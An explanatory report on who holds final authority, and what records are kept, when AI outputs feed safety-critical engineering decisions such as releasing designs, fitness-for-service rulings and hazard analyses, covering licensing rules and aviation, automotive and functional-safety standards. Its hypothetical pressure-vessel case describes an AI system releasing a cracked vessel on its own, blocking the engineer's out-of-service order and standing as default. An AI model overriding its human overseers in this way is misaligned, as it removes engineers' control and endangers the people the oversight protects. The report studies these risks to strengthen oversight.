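# Human override and audit records for AI in safety-critical engineering decisions

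## What does it mean for an AI output to override an engineer?

Safety-critical engineering is the design, inspection and maintenance of things whose failure can kill people, such as bridges, aircraft, pressure vessels and reactors. Licences, standards and approval procedures limit who may make the decisions those lives depend on. AI systems now do part of the preparatory work for such decisions, including drafting geometry, setting up stress analyses and listing hazards. Once an AI output bears on a decision, it matters who makes the final decision when the engineer disagrees with the output, and what record would let an outsider check that decision afterwards.

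An override occurs when one party's conclusion takes effect despite another's contrary conclusion. An engineer overrides an AI output by rejecting it. An AI output can also override an engineer, even though software has no official position and is not accountable to a licensing board. This happens when a procedure written by a person gives the output precedence, or when a manager chooses to follow it over the engineer's opinion.

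### Three decisions and the terms they involve

A structural design has no effect on anyone until somebody releases it. Release makes a drawing, calculation or decision valid for use, so that a workshop may cut metal to it. The person entitled to release a design is a qualified engineer, someone whom a licence, an appointment or an approved organisation authorises to take or sign that particular decision. United States licensing law also requires "responsible charge", meaning control over the work that the engineer seals. AI has come close to the point of release. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (2026) describes AI agents that work with conventional solvers to generate designs, some of which beat human-optimised baselines on key metrics, but it leaves ultimate accountability with the engineer who submits the design.

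The second decision is whether a component already in service can stay in use after an inspector finds a crack in it. Engineers decide this with a fitness-for-service assessment, which determines whether the equipment can run safely for the rest of its life or until the next inspection, according to Southwest Research Institute's *Fitness for Service*. The American standard, API 579-1/ASME FFS-1, defines these assessments as "quantitative engineering evaluations" (quoted in Inspectioneering, 2019, a trade publication). Before there was a standard, the answer depended heavily on the engineer's analytical skill, according to Inspectioneering's *Fitness-for-Service Assessment* (2013). The standard reduced that dependence but did not end it, because engineers still had to choose between API 579 and its British counterpart, BS 7910. *Which Procedures for Fitness-for-Service Assessment* (Wintle,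 2003), a conference paper, is devoted to that choice.

Engineering judgement is a conclusion that an engineer reaches where codes, calculation and test data do not settle the matter. It draws partly on tacit knowledge, which people show in skilled performance but have not stated, or cannot state in full. Theorists dispute how much tacit knowledge could ever be written down.

Accepting a hazard analysis calls for still more judgement, because the engineer must decide that nothing important is missing. The analysis identifies circumstances in which a system and its surroundings could combine to cause harm. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, consider it harder than writing good safety requirements and hold that it needs human skill and experience whatever checks a computer can run. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, points out that nobody can verify,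 before a system enters service, that the list of failures is complete. Five experienced engineers will draw five different fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of failures) for the same system.

The hazard analysis then feeds into an assurance case, also called a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An authority may rely on that case for certification, its formal finding that a product, tool or organisation meets stated safety requirements. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) lists certification as the last of eight steps in a functional safety assessment and notes that only some sectors and jurisdictions require it. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only airplanes, engines and propellers, and considers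 software only as part of a particular function in a particular airplane. The agency issues no certificates for AI models, so nobody can use one to settle a disagreement with an engineer.

### Decisions before operation and decisions during it

The engineer makes all three decisions before the moment of danger. The engineer usually has days or weeks, works from drawings and data, and sets the conditions under which other people will later fly or work. Control actions, by contrast, happen during operation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of an air traffic controller who accepts, overrides or modifies an AI recommendation while aircraft are moving through the sector. A supervisor may also switch the system off. The controller is the end user, the person who works with the AI system in service.

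Much of the guidance on human oversight concerns that end user. For example, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency sorts AI applications into "assistance to human" and "human-AI teaming". Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, notes that the sublevels of this scale depend on the function the AI performs and the authority the end user keeps. The scale fits pilots and controllers well, but it does not settle what authority an engineer keeps over an AI-drafted hazard analysis three years before the first flight.

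That gap matters if disasters often begin outside the cockpit, and Bloomfield and Rushby's account of modern aircraft suggests they do. They claim that no accidents have come from failing to verify that the implementation met its safety requirements, and that every failure was due to requirements that had not dealt with some hazard. Their worst example is the pair of Boeing 737 crashes involving the flight-control software MCAS, where the design process had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single angle-of-attack sensor. They also propose grading the decision separately from the system, by asking how much harm could occur before anyone detects a bad decision and whether recovery is possible. By that measure, a bad release can be worse than a control error, because a controller may see a bad resolution within minutes, whereas a wrongly approved pressure vessel can run for years before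 it bursts.

### Five ways an AI output can prevail

Suppose a chemical plant shuts down for inspection and an ultrasonic scan shows a crack beside a weld in a pressure vessel. An AI system assesses the scan and the operating history and rates the vessel "fit for service" until the next shutdown, two years away. The plant's qualified engineer disagrees. She has seen this grade of steel crack faster than the handbooks predict in plants that start and stop often, as this one has begun to do.

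*Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (2026) describes one way such a verdict could be produced. Language-model agents turn a plain-language problem into a calculation, and conventional solvers then compute the failure probability P_f and the reliability index β, which expresses the margin against failure in standard deviations. Under the usual normal approximation, P_f = Φ(−β), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a β of 3 means a failure probability of about 1 in 740. The language model does none of this arithmetic, but it chooses the category of method beforehand, and the study's small planning model chose correctly 65% of the time after special tuning. A precise probability can therefore be the answer to the wrong problem, which is the kind of error the engineer worries about with starts and stops.

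If the plant has connected the AI system directly to its maintenance records, the system can release the vessel without a human decision. It changes the vessel's status to "fit" and operators restart the vessel, with no step at which the engineer can register disagreement.

Automatic release can be reasonable for some steps. Tan ran a structural analysis of a wing spar, divided into 17 units of work, in which an AI-written CAD program had to pass 23 fixed checks. The program passed, and its geometry entered the analysis on the basis of those checks alone. Later, the computed stresses looked favourable, but there was not enough evidence of mesh convergence (that the answer stops changing as the analyst refines the grid), so Tan's procedure withheld the pass and referred the question to engineering judgement. Tan was testing their own framework in one bounded study, and does not claim certification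 or structural safety for the result. Still, the study shows that the case for automatic release varies between steps, and predicting crack growth under a new pattern of operation seems closer to the stress step than to the geometry step.

**Blocking the engineer's release.** The engineer tries to release an order taking the vessel out of service, but the work-order system rejects it. The system accepts such orders only for equipment with the status "unfit", and the AI output has set the vessel's status to "fit".

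The same mechanism looks harmless if the two opinions are swapped. If the output were "unfit" and the engineer wanted to restart, the plant would normally lose some production because of the block, but nobody would be endangered. Anyone who wants to forbid AI outputs from overriding engineers has to decide whether to forbid this kind of block too.

**Standing as the default.** The verdict takes effect after 48 hours unless the engineer contests it. How much the right to contest protects her depends on what she must show. The classic warning, though it involved no AI, is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C) because cold might slow the O-rings that sealed the booster joints. Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, told the Presidential Commission on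 the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly, but that on the evening before the launch it was trying to prove to NASA that the motor would not work, and could not. A default of "fit" puts the vessel's engineer in Lund's position, because she would have to prove that the crack will grow to failure when she has only good reason to doubt that the vessel is safe.

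**Signature without examination.** On the last day of the shutdown, the engineer receives a hundred assessments, all marked "fit", and approves the batch without opening this vessel's file. She would have disagreed if she had opened it. Strictly, this is not an override, because she never formed the contrary conclusion. A rule against overrides alone would therefore miss it, although the vessel restarts just as it would after an override. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without weighing other evidence, makes such a signature more likely.

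Siddique describes a subtler version in hazard analysis. An engineer who thinks of a hazard that the AI did not list may doubt herself and drop it, but keep the hazards they both found. This is part of a theoretical model that draws on older psychology, and he did not measure the effect in safety engineers. If he is right, an AI's omission can override an engineer even when she has read the file.

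**Management preference.** The engineer examines the file and refuses to sign. The plant manager, who has both opinions, follows the AI output and orders the restart. The manager overrides the engineer and uses the output as the reason. Thiokol's managers had no such output when Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, called for a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. With an AI output on file that supported his choice, Mason could have presented it as a technical decision.

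Whether a rule should cover this case is debatable. Roger Boisjoly, one of the two engineers who kept objecting to the launch that night, told the Commission that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer and then decide.

A requirement that some human decide before restart would rule out the automatic release but allow the batch signature and the manager's order.

### Why authority and record belong together

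Giving the engineer the final decision does not help her much if she cannot explain why she disagrees. When Boisjoly was asked in front of NASA to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, only that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". He had some evidence from inspecting joints after an earlier cold launch. He had found jet-black grease where hot gas had blown past the seal, over a wider arc than after a launch at 75°F. Someone on the call replied that the warm launch had shown blow-by too. The objection was valid but limited, and Boisjoly had no further data to answer it.

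Boisjoly's case does not show that an engineer's unexplained hunch should prevail. People remember him because the shuttle was lost; an engineer who opposes a launch on a feeling and turns out to be wrong is much less likely to be remembered. On the night of the decision, the two would look alike. The burden of proof can reasonably vary. If the procedure requires evidence that the vessel is safe, an engineer's specific but unquantified doubt may be enough to keep it shut. If it requires evidence of danger, the same doubt will be overruled by a β of 3, and she will find it hard to defend herself to a manager who is counting the lost production.

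Records also fail in the opposite way, when they show an approval that no judgement supports. Since 1982, NASA had classed the shuttle's O-rings as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle or kill people aboard. Anyone who later read the flight readiness file would have seen a complete set of approvals, but the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found no mention of the O-ring problems in the signed certificate of flight readiness or in several inches of paper from the readiness reviews.

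The Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, although its safety case had been signed off. Charles Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009), recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the safety case took four years to prepare and was signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. It left 40% of the risks open or poorly mitigated, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. According to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the wing commander who signed it had failed to check carefully. He had the authority to accept the case, and his acceptance was on record, but Tan states that a recorded acceptance gives an artefact authority without making it correct.

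Reasons written down after a decision are a poor substitute for reasons recorded at the time. According to *AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026), the most persistent vulnerability in safety-critical systems engineering is that teams reconstruct their reasons later, for a certification review, instead of recording them when they decide. Language models probably make this worse, since they can write a fluent rationale for the vessel's restart even if nobody had one at the time.

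A fuller record is also in the engineer's interest. Ryan, Porter and Fearnley (2025) warn in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems* that the human in the loop may be unfairly blamed after an accident, and that the "many hands" in a development project can hide who was responsible for what. If the plant's file holds her signature on the batch but not the model version, its inputs or the time she received the hundred assessments, hers will be the only name an investigator finds there.

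Reading the file more closely will not always show whether the engineer who signed it gave it any thought. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which concerns AI developers and not engineering firms, suggests a more direct test, which is mixing deliberately flawed proposals with real ones and measuring the share of flawed proposals that human reviewers override. A plant could do the same by adding an assessment with a known error to the batch and checking whether an engineer signs it, with a safeguard to stop the flawed assessment before restart.

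## What must an engineer do before signing work that AI helped produce?

In the United States, state law lets an engineer seal a drawing or calculation only if she was in responsible charge of the work. A licensing board can find out whether she thought about the work by asking her questions about it, and California defines responsible charge partly by the questions she must be able to answer. The duty is older than AI drafting tools and applies no matter how much of the work they did.

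### What responsible charge requires

California's 1977 definition, *Responsible Charge* in the California Code of Regulations (last amended in 2005), covers decisions that could create a hazard to life, health, property or public welfare. The engineer must make those decisions herself, or review and approve them before anyone carries them out. They include which alternatives to investigate; which standards, methods and materials to use; how to test the result; and how to operate and maintain it. If others supply design criteria or technical recommendations, she must determine whether they apply to her project before using them.

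The drafters probably had consultants and manufacturers in mind when they wrote "others", but an AI output can be a technical recommendation too. In the reliability study described earlier, a language model chose the category of calculation. Choosing a method is on California's list, so an engineer who checks the reliability index but not the choice of method has left one of her own decisions to the software. The same thing happens less visibly when an AI system generates fifty layouts and shows her the best three, because she can review those three thoroughly without knowing what it discarded.

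The questions come from licensed engineers who are competent in the same branch. Under the California Code of Regulations, the signing engineer's answers must have enough detail "to leave little question as to the engineer's technical knowledge" of the work. They might ask about the design criteria, the method of analysis, the choice of materials or the cost of other solutions. She only has to show that she made or approved the decisions and knew enough to do so, not defend them as she would against a hostile lawyer. An engineer who had read the file and could explain why the AI system's method suited the vessel would pass, even if she had calculated nothing herself. The engineer who signed a hundred vessel assessments in one batch would fail on every file she had not opened. The test's weakness is that somebody has to ask the questions, and by the time a board does, the engineer may have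 had months to study a file that she signed unread.

California also lets an engineer take over a project from a colleague who is no longer available, as long as she exercises the same control and accepts responsibility for the decisions. Adopting an AI-drafted design is similar to this, so the rule suggests that the signer need not have produced the work. But the original engineer generally remains responsible for her own part of a project. An AI system has no licence, so an engineer who adopts its design has no earlier licensee to share responsibility with.

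Rule 56.0701 of title 21 of the North Carolina Administrative Code forbids licensees to sign or seal a document unless they were in responsible charge of the work. *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, 2025) explains how this rule applies to AI. According to the guidelines, the engineer should exercise the authority to "change, reject or approve" both the work in progress and the final product, and to direct the work throughout its development.

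California's wording seems to allow one thorough review at the end, if it comes before implementation. North Carolina's is harder to satisfy with a system that returns a finished design in ten minutes, because the engineer has no work in progress to direct. A firm could solve this by splitting the job into stages, as Tan did with the wing spar. The engineer would then approve the loads before the AI system builds the model, and approve the model before the system runs the analysis.

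An engineer in responsible charge can therefore override the AI system. If a manager or a procedure takes that power away, she is no longer in responsible charge and should not seal the work. The plant manager who ordered the restart could not claim responsible charge by rank either, because California excludes management control from the term unless the manager exercises independent engineering judgement. These rules govern only the seal, so if the plant can restart the vessel without one, the engineer cannot prevent the restart by refusing to seal the work.

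### "Shall" and "should" in the new guidance

The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), the association of 69 American licensing boards, writes the Model Law and Model Rules that states can use as templates. In 2025 it adopted Position Statement 6.10 on AI. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to its licensees with a covering letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026). NCEES's *Minutes and Reference Material* (2025) also lists AI among the workshop subjects at the August 2025 annual meeting, a month after North Carolina approved its own guidelines.

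"Shall" and "must" normally impose a duty, and "should" makes a recommendation. Boards take the difference seriously. Under one proposal in NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026), licensees who learn of a violation that may affect public safety "shall" report it to the board and "should" (changed from "may") report it to other authorities.

| Subject | NCEES Position Statement 6.10 | North Carolina guidelines |
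|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | **Must** ensure that AI outputs fit public protection, professional standards and regulations | **Shall** maintain responsible charge over all aspects of the work |
| Control | Licensees oversee and validate "all critical processes" (neither "must" nor "should") | **Shall** exercise direct control; **should** be directly involved in reviewing work in progress and the final product |
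| Competence | **Must not** use AI to practise outside their competence; **should** keep up with AI's capabilities and limits | **Shall** work only within their competence; **should not** use AI on a project where they lack established competence |
| Checking outputs | **Must** assess outputs critically and check them independently before implementation | **Shall** be able to reproduce the output independently of any AI program |
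| Answering questions | No clause | **Should** know the project well enough to answer questions about the decisions |
| Data | **Must** follow legal and ethical standards, and recognise that privacy and security are critical | **Shall** manage the data they give to AI systems with integrity and security, using only data they have verified |
| Bias | **Should** monitor models for bias | No clause |
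| Records | **Should** document methods, data sources and assumptions | **Should** keep calculations, drawings, inputs and outputs; **shall** keep records in a manner that supports the claim of responsible charge |
| Boards' own task | **Should** develop specific guidelines or rules | No clause |

In North Carolina's guideline, the words "shall" and "should" don't reliably show what binds the engineer. Several of the "should" items, including the authority to reject work and the ability to answer questions, quote existing wording on responsible charge, so an engineer who treated them as optional would risk her licence. The guideline uses "shall" for the requirement that she be able to reproduce the output, but the North Carolina board cites no rule for it. Because a guideline normally explains rules rather than creating them, this requirement may be less binding than some of the "should"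 items.

The Idaho board's letter of January 23, 2026 told licensees that Idaho had not adopted the NCEES statement into law or rule, but that reading it was prudent and more guidance or regulation might follow. Statement 6.10 is therefore not binding on an Idaho engineer who skips the independent check, but her board could presumably still discipline her under its ordinary rules if the sealed work turned out to be bad.

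Both documents have record-keeping clauses, but their stated aim is only to support the licensee's claim that she was in responsible charge. Besides inputs and outputs, the North Carolina guidelines list processing methods, assessments of the AI tool and validation procedures. Neither document calls for a record of why she accepted or rejected particular outputs, so a file could support her claim without including her reasons. Neither calls for recording the model version or specifies how long to keep the file.

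NCEES does not appear to have gone further at its August 2026 annual meeting in Henderson, Nevada. The agenda in NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026) has 96 motions, none with AI as a listed topic. Delegates could still propose new business at the meeting, but NCEES announced only election results afterwards. Its meeting page links to minutes for 2025 but not 2026. Position Statement 6.10 probably stands as adopted, although the 2026 minutes could show otherwise.

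In the motions closest to this subject, NCEES proposed to clarify what a seal and a digital signature mean and to move part of the wording from its Model Rules to its Model Law. Under the Model Rules, a digital signature must be unique to the signer, verifiable and under the signer's sole control, and it must become invalid if anyone changes the data in the document. These conditions protect the document after the engineer signs it, but they don't show what the engineer did before signing.

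There seems to be no published case yet of a board disciplining an engineer for sealing AI-assisted work. However, many state boards have seen more cases of alleged sealing fraud, according to the licensure committee's report to NCEES. Some online brokers sell "sealed" engineering work under seals copied from real professionals or invented. The committee attributes this to technology and the internet in general, without singling out AI, and accepts that its new definitions will not stop it. For anyone who relies on seals, forgery is a more basic problem than careless review, because an engineer may never have seen the work.

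### Could the engineer reproduce the output without AI?

The North Carolina board wants the licensee to "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". Under a later, softer clause, the licensee should be able to understand and replicate the results and, "if necessary", reproduce them. How much AI-assisted work this rules out depends on what the AI system produced.

Suppose that it designed a steel floor beam 6 metres long, supported at both ends and carrying 20 kilonewtons per metre. The largest bending moment is

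M = wL²/8 = 20 × 6²/8 = 90 kN·m.

If the beam's section modulus (its geometric resistance to bending) is 500 cm³, the peak stress is the bending moment M divided by the section modulus, or 180 megapascals. Ordinary structural steel yields at about 275 megapascals, so the beam has a reasonable margin. An engineer can do this calculation on paper in a few minutes.

But she has reproduced only the arithmetic. If the AI system read the load from the wrong table and the true figure is 30 kilonewtons per metre, the true stress is 270 megapascals and almost no margin remains. Her calculation would still agree with the AI system's because both used the same wrong load. To catch that mistake, she has to follow the board's separate requirement to use only verified data.

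A large finite-element model is harder to reproduce. It divides a structure into small pieces and solves for all of them together, perhaps with two million unknowns. Nobody can do that by hand, but the board's wording excludes only AI programs, so the engineer may use a conventional solver. If she reruns the input file that the AI system wrote, she will get the same stresses in an hour, but she will also repeat any mistake in the supports or loads. Building a new model from the drawings without AI would reproduce the result in a meaningful sense, but it may take her weeks and use up all the time the AI system saved.

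Most engineers would do something in between. They would confirm that the forces at the supports add up to the applied load, estimate one simple part by hand, and repeat the analysis with a finer grid. Suppose the peak stress comes out as 180, then 192, then 198 megapascals as the engineer halves the grid spacing each time. The increases are 12 and then 6. If each further increase is half the one before, the rest add up to about 6, and the answer settles near 204. The latest result would then be about 3% too low. None of these steps reproduces the output, but together they would probably reveal more errors than rerunning the file. They fit the "independent checks" in the NCEES statement well, but they satisfy North Carolina's wording only if the board reads it generously.

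A learned surrogate is an AI model trained on the results of many solver runs to predict the stress in a new design in milliseconds. An engineer might use one to search ten thousand bracket shapes, then run the conventional solver on the shape she prefers. The final design passes the test because the solver can calculate its stress without the surrogate. The 9,999 rejected shapes fail because only the surrogate evaluated them, and in California the selection of alternatives is also an engineering decision.

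The engineer could check 60 of the shapes, chosen at random. If the surrogate is within tolerance on every one, she can be about 95% confident that it is out of tolerance on fewer than 5% of the shapes, since 0.95⁶⁰ is roughly 0.05. This result holds only for the set of shapes she sampled from, and it does not tell her which shapes the surrogate gets wrong.

The test is most restrictive when the engineer has no solver to use instead. An AI system that rates cracks after training on thousands of inspection records may have learned a pattern that no handbook contains. The engineer can carry out a conventional fitness-for-service assessment and compare the verdicts. If they agree, she can sign on the strength of her own assessment. If they disagree, she cannot reproduce the AI system's verdict, and under a strict reading she may not rely on it. The test therefore permits AI only where it matches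 what engineers can already do, even though it might do better elsewhere. This caution is sensible when the AI system rates a vessel "fit". When it rates the vessel "unfit", the engineer would be unwise to ignore the warning just because she cannot derive it, and the guidelines do not stop her from inspecting the vessel again in response.

A literal reading cannot be right, because experienced engineers draw different fault trees for the same system, as Siddique noted, and so cannot reproduce even each other's hazard analyses. It is better to read "capable" as meaning that the licensee must have the skill to do this kind of work without AI, whether or not she repeats it each time. That reading fits the board's advice not to use AI on a project where the licensee lacks established competence, and it would stop a bridge engineer from sealing an AI-designed pressure vessel. It would not establish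 that any particular output is correct. The independent check in the NCEES statement is therefore the more useful of the two demands, even though NCEES lets the engineer decide how much checking is enough.

### Work that nobody has to seal

An engineer may also have to sign a design that contains an AI system, whether or not AI helped draft it. *The Engineer's Duty in the Age of Industrial AI* (2026), an article by the engineer Steve Yates in the magazine of the National Society of Professional Engineers, starts from a 2023 accident at an Australian coal mine. Driverless trucks had lost contact with their central systems, and an excavator operator climbed out of his cab during the outage. As he was returning, the link came back and a truck reversed into the excavator. Nobody was hurt. Yates wants any engineer who stamps such a design to ask what authority governed the truck's return to autonomous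 operation and whether anyone could reconstruct the sequence of decisions afterwards.

Yates advises engineers to request a specification of what the AI system may do while it is disconnected. If the supplier has none, he says the engineer should document the gap as a finding and put the risk assessment in the project record. Outages are foreseeable, since even a connection guaranteed 99.9% of the time can be down for almost nine hours a year. Yates bases this duty on the first canon of NSPE's code of ethics, which is to hold public safety, health and welfare paramount. His concern is narrower than that of the North Carolina guidelines, but he asks for more extensive records. He also wants the machine to log its decisions, including the constraints, data and model behind each one.

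These duties are easiest to enforce when the engineer needs a licence. Many American states have an industrial exemption, which lets engineers work without a licence on their employer's own products or facilities. The details vary by state, but the exemption commonly covers people who design aircraft, cars and machinery. Some of them hold a licence anyway, but their employer does not need a seal to release a drawing, so a licensing board is unlikely to ask them how an AI system chose the method of analysis.

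In 2022, NSPE's magazine published an article titled *The Industrial Exemption Justification No Longer Exists*. The traditional case for the exemption is that the manufacturer is accountable for its products through liability and, in some industries, government product approval. AI weakens that case somewhat, because liability comes after the harm and product approval may not cover an engineer's individual decision to accept or reject an AI output. Ending the exemption would bring a very large number of engineers under licensing boards that have so far produced mostly guidance on AI, and it would not by itself make anyone review the work more carefully.

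The exemption also weakens the position of the engineer who doubts the pressure vessel. If her state requires a sealed assessment before restart, she can refuse to seal it, and the plant must find another licensed engineer willing to take responsibility for the decision. If she works under an exemption and no other rule requires her approval, the plant manager can restart the vessel based on the AI output alone.

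## Do certification standards and AI law already give people the last word?

A licensing board cannot help an engineer who works without a seal when her manager prefers the AI output to her opinion. She might look to her industry's certification standards or to the European Union's AI Act. Most of these protect someone's authority over an AI system, but usually that person is the pilot, controller or operator who works with it in service, not the engineer who approves a design. Several are also only guidance or drafts.

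### Aviation sorts AI by what the end user can still do

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency sorts AI applications into four levels (EASA, 2026). At Level 0, the AI gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. At Level 1, it helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide. At Level 2, it decides or acts automatically under human oversight. At Level 3, it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

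A person can override the AI's decisions at Level 3A of EASA's scale but not at Level 3B, according to Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, in Halldale's trade article *Navigating the Runway*. The scale therefore includes AI that nobody in service can overrule, and it classifies systems without prohibiting any of them. Mitchell adds that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and expects them at Level 3B in 2050, so for now the limit is mostly practical.

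The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that human operators must remain the sole decision-making authority, and it warned against rules that could be read as granting AI even limited operational authority. Level 2, where the AI may act automatically under oversight, already seems to go further than the association would like.

The levels do not cover the engineer who reviews an AI-drafted hazard analysis, because she is not the end user. For AI tools that an approved organisation uses in its own work, EASA instead asks whether the tool needs qualification.

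EASA's proposed rules don't bind anyone yet. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in all branches of aviation. EASA told Halldale that the proposal would at first limit how critical an AI system's function may be, and would prevent safety-related AI from continuing to learn in service. Neither limit would determine who prevails when a person and an AI system disagree.

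A second proposal will connect the general framework to existing aviation regulations. It had probably not appeared by September 2026, because EASA's list of recent work for the conference includes NPA 2025-07 but no successor. It could matter more to engineers than the first. The terms of reference in EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* list the initial airworthiness regulation, which governs the approval of aircraft designs, among those to be amended. They also list approved design organisations among those affected. The regulation already requires these organisations to check independently their own demonstrations that a design complies. In practice, compliance verification engineers do this and sign the documents. A rule on whether an AI output may overrule one of these engineers would fit in that regulation, although the terms of reference do not commit EASA to writing one.

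EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The new issue extends the guidance to more autonomous systems, classed as Level 3. According to the consultation notice (EASA, 2026), these include operations in which the human end user is "either remotely present, or not present". If nobody is there to override the AI in flight, safety depends even more on the people who approved the design.

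Concept papers are guidance, but they can gain legal force for a particular product. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), the agency was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. A special condition is a requirement that an authority writes for one product because existing rules do not cover a novel feature, and the manufacturer has to meet it to get the product certified.

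The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, states that AI may control some flight functions but "is not accountable for anything". The designer and maintainer are accountable unless the law places responsibility elsewhere. Companies are also responsible for their products and their demonstrations of compliance, however they create the documents. If a language model compiled a list of hazards and missed one, the manufacturer would still be responsible for the omission.

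The FAA places responsibility on the company, but this does not settle who has authority over a decision. A company can accept responsibility and still let a manager follow the AI output against an engineer's advice. The roadmap is also a plan rather than a rule. It scheduled a draft policy statement for late 2024 that would tell applicants to disclose any AI in their systems and any use of AI to prepare their documents, and it set no date for formal advisory circulars.

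In the roadmap, the FAA also wants research into whether a language model could review all the compliance reports for gaps and discrepancies, because modern aircraft are too complex for one person to read and remember the whole design. Such a review would be worthless if its findings could never contradict an engineer.

Two industry bodies, SAE's G-34 committee in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, have been drafting a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for AI in aviation products. It addresses a traceability problem. In conventional development, engineers derive detailed requirements from general ones and can show why each part of the software is there. A neural network may have thousands of weights, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. In 2024 the FAA listed the standard's date as "TBD", and in May 2026 *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) still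 described most certification guidance as exploratory. The draft covers assurance of a learned model in a product, so it would not obviously help an engineer who disagrees with a design assistant.

### Relying on a tool without checking it again

Tool qualification comes closer to the engineer's position. It is the evidence a standard requires to show that she can rely on a software tool for a particular task. EASA's general principle is that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

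For aviation software, the qualification standard is DO-330, known in Europe as ED-215. It works with DO-178C, which grades airborne software from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where it has no effect on safety. DO-330 has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. The level depends on the software's grade and on what the tool could do wrong:

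| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when the company also uses its result to drop some other check | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, with all other checks still in place | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Suppose a language model turns written requirements into code for a Level A flight control system. If engineers review and test the code exactly as they would a colleague's, the model needs no qualification, because nobody is relying on it. If the manufacturer wants to skip those checks, the model must be qualified to TQL-1, which means its developer would have to specify, build and verify it almost as rigorously as Level A software. A general-purpose language model is very unlikely to meet that standard, because its behaviour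 comes from training and its supplier may replace it within months.

DO-330 therefore keeps people, or some other trusted check, between a language model and the aircraft by making it very expensive to qualify the model. It contains no rule about whose opinion prevails. Qualification allows an engineer to skip a check but does not oblige her to accept the output. If she checks anyway and disagrees, what happens next depends on the company's own procedures. Her position may well be weaker than with an unqualified tool, because a manager can point to a file of evidence that the tool works, and she has only one case in which she thinks it failed.

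ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, uses a simpler scheme. The company first asks whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related part or fail to detect one. If not, the tool gets the lowest tool confidence level, TCL1, and needs no qualification. If so, the company estimates how likely the tool's mistakes are to be prevented or caught. High confidence gives TCL1, medium gives TCL2 and low gives TCL3. Tools at TCL2 and TCL3 require qualification.

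The classification is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that reviewers catch mistakes in AI outputs. Suppose a company uses an AI system to write test cases for a braking controller. If the company claims that an engineer's review will almost certainly catch a missing test, the system is classified as TCL1 and does not need to be qualified. If the engineer only skims the list, the company has neither a proven tool nor a reliable check.

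ISO 26262's tool confidence requirements apply to software that helps engineers develop the car. AI that runs in the car, such as the battery charge estimator studied in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), falls under a newer document, ISO/PAS 8800. Companies use it with ISO 26262, and also with ISO 21448 if the vehicle has complex sensors such as cameras or radar.

Outside aviation and cars, companies often use IEC 61508, the basic international standard for functional safety. It covers electronic systems that keep plant and machinery safe, such as emergency shutdown systems. IEC (2025) circulated a draft third edition of the standard's software part for a vote. The draft has an annex on confidence in offline support tools, which engineers use during development and which do not run in the plant. The annex is normative, so a company that claims compliance would have to follow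 it. It includes a procedure for classifying a tool in the context of its use, which would be a natural place to address AI design assistants.

### What IEC 61508 advises against

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4. A SIL 4 function may fail dangerously at most about once in a hundred million hours. On the Copenhagen Metro, for example, the interlocking that keeps trains on separate routes is SIL 4 and door management is SIL 3, according to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

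The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, has one line about AI in its table of design techniques, "artificial intelligence – fault correction". *AI at work* (Becker, Junginger and colleagues, 2021) describes this technique as "neither recommended nor not recommended" at SIL 1. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) points out that it is not recommended at SIL 2, 3 and 4.

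This line is much narrower than a ban on AI. Braband and Schäbe, who worked for Siemens Mobility and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, read it as applying to a control system that uses AI to respond to its own faults while running. That could make the system unpredictable just when something has gone wrong. They argue that AI performing the system's ordinary function is a feature of the design, not a reaction to a fault. An AI system that advises an engineer months before the plant starts up is even further from the case in the table.

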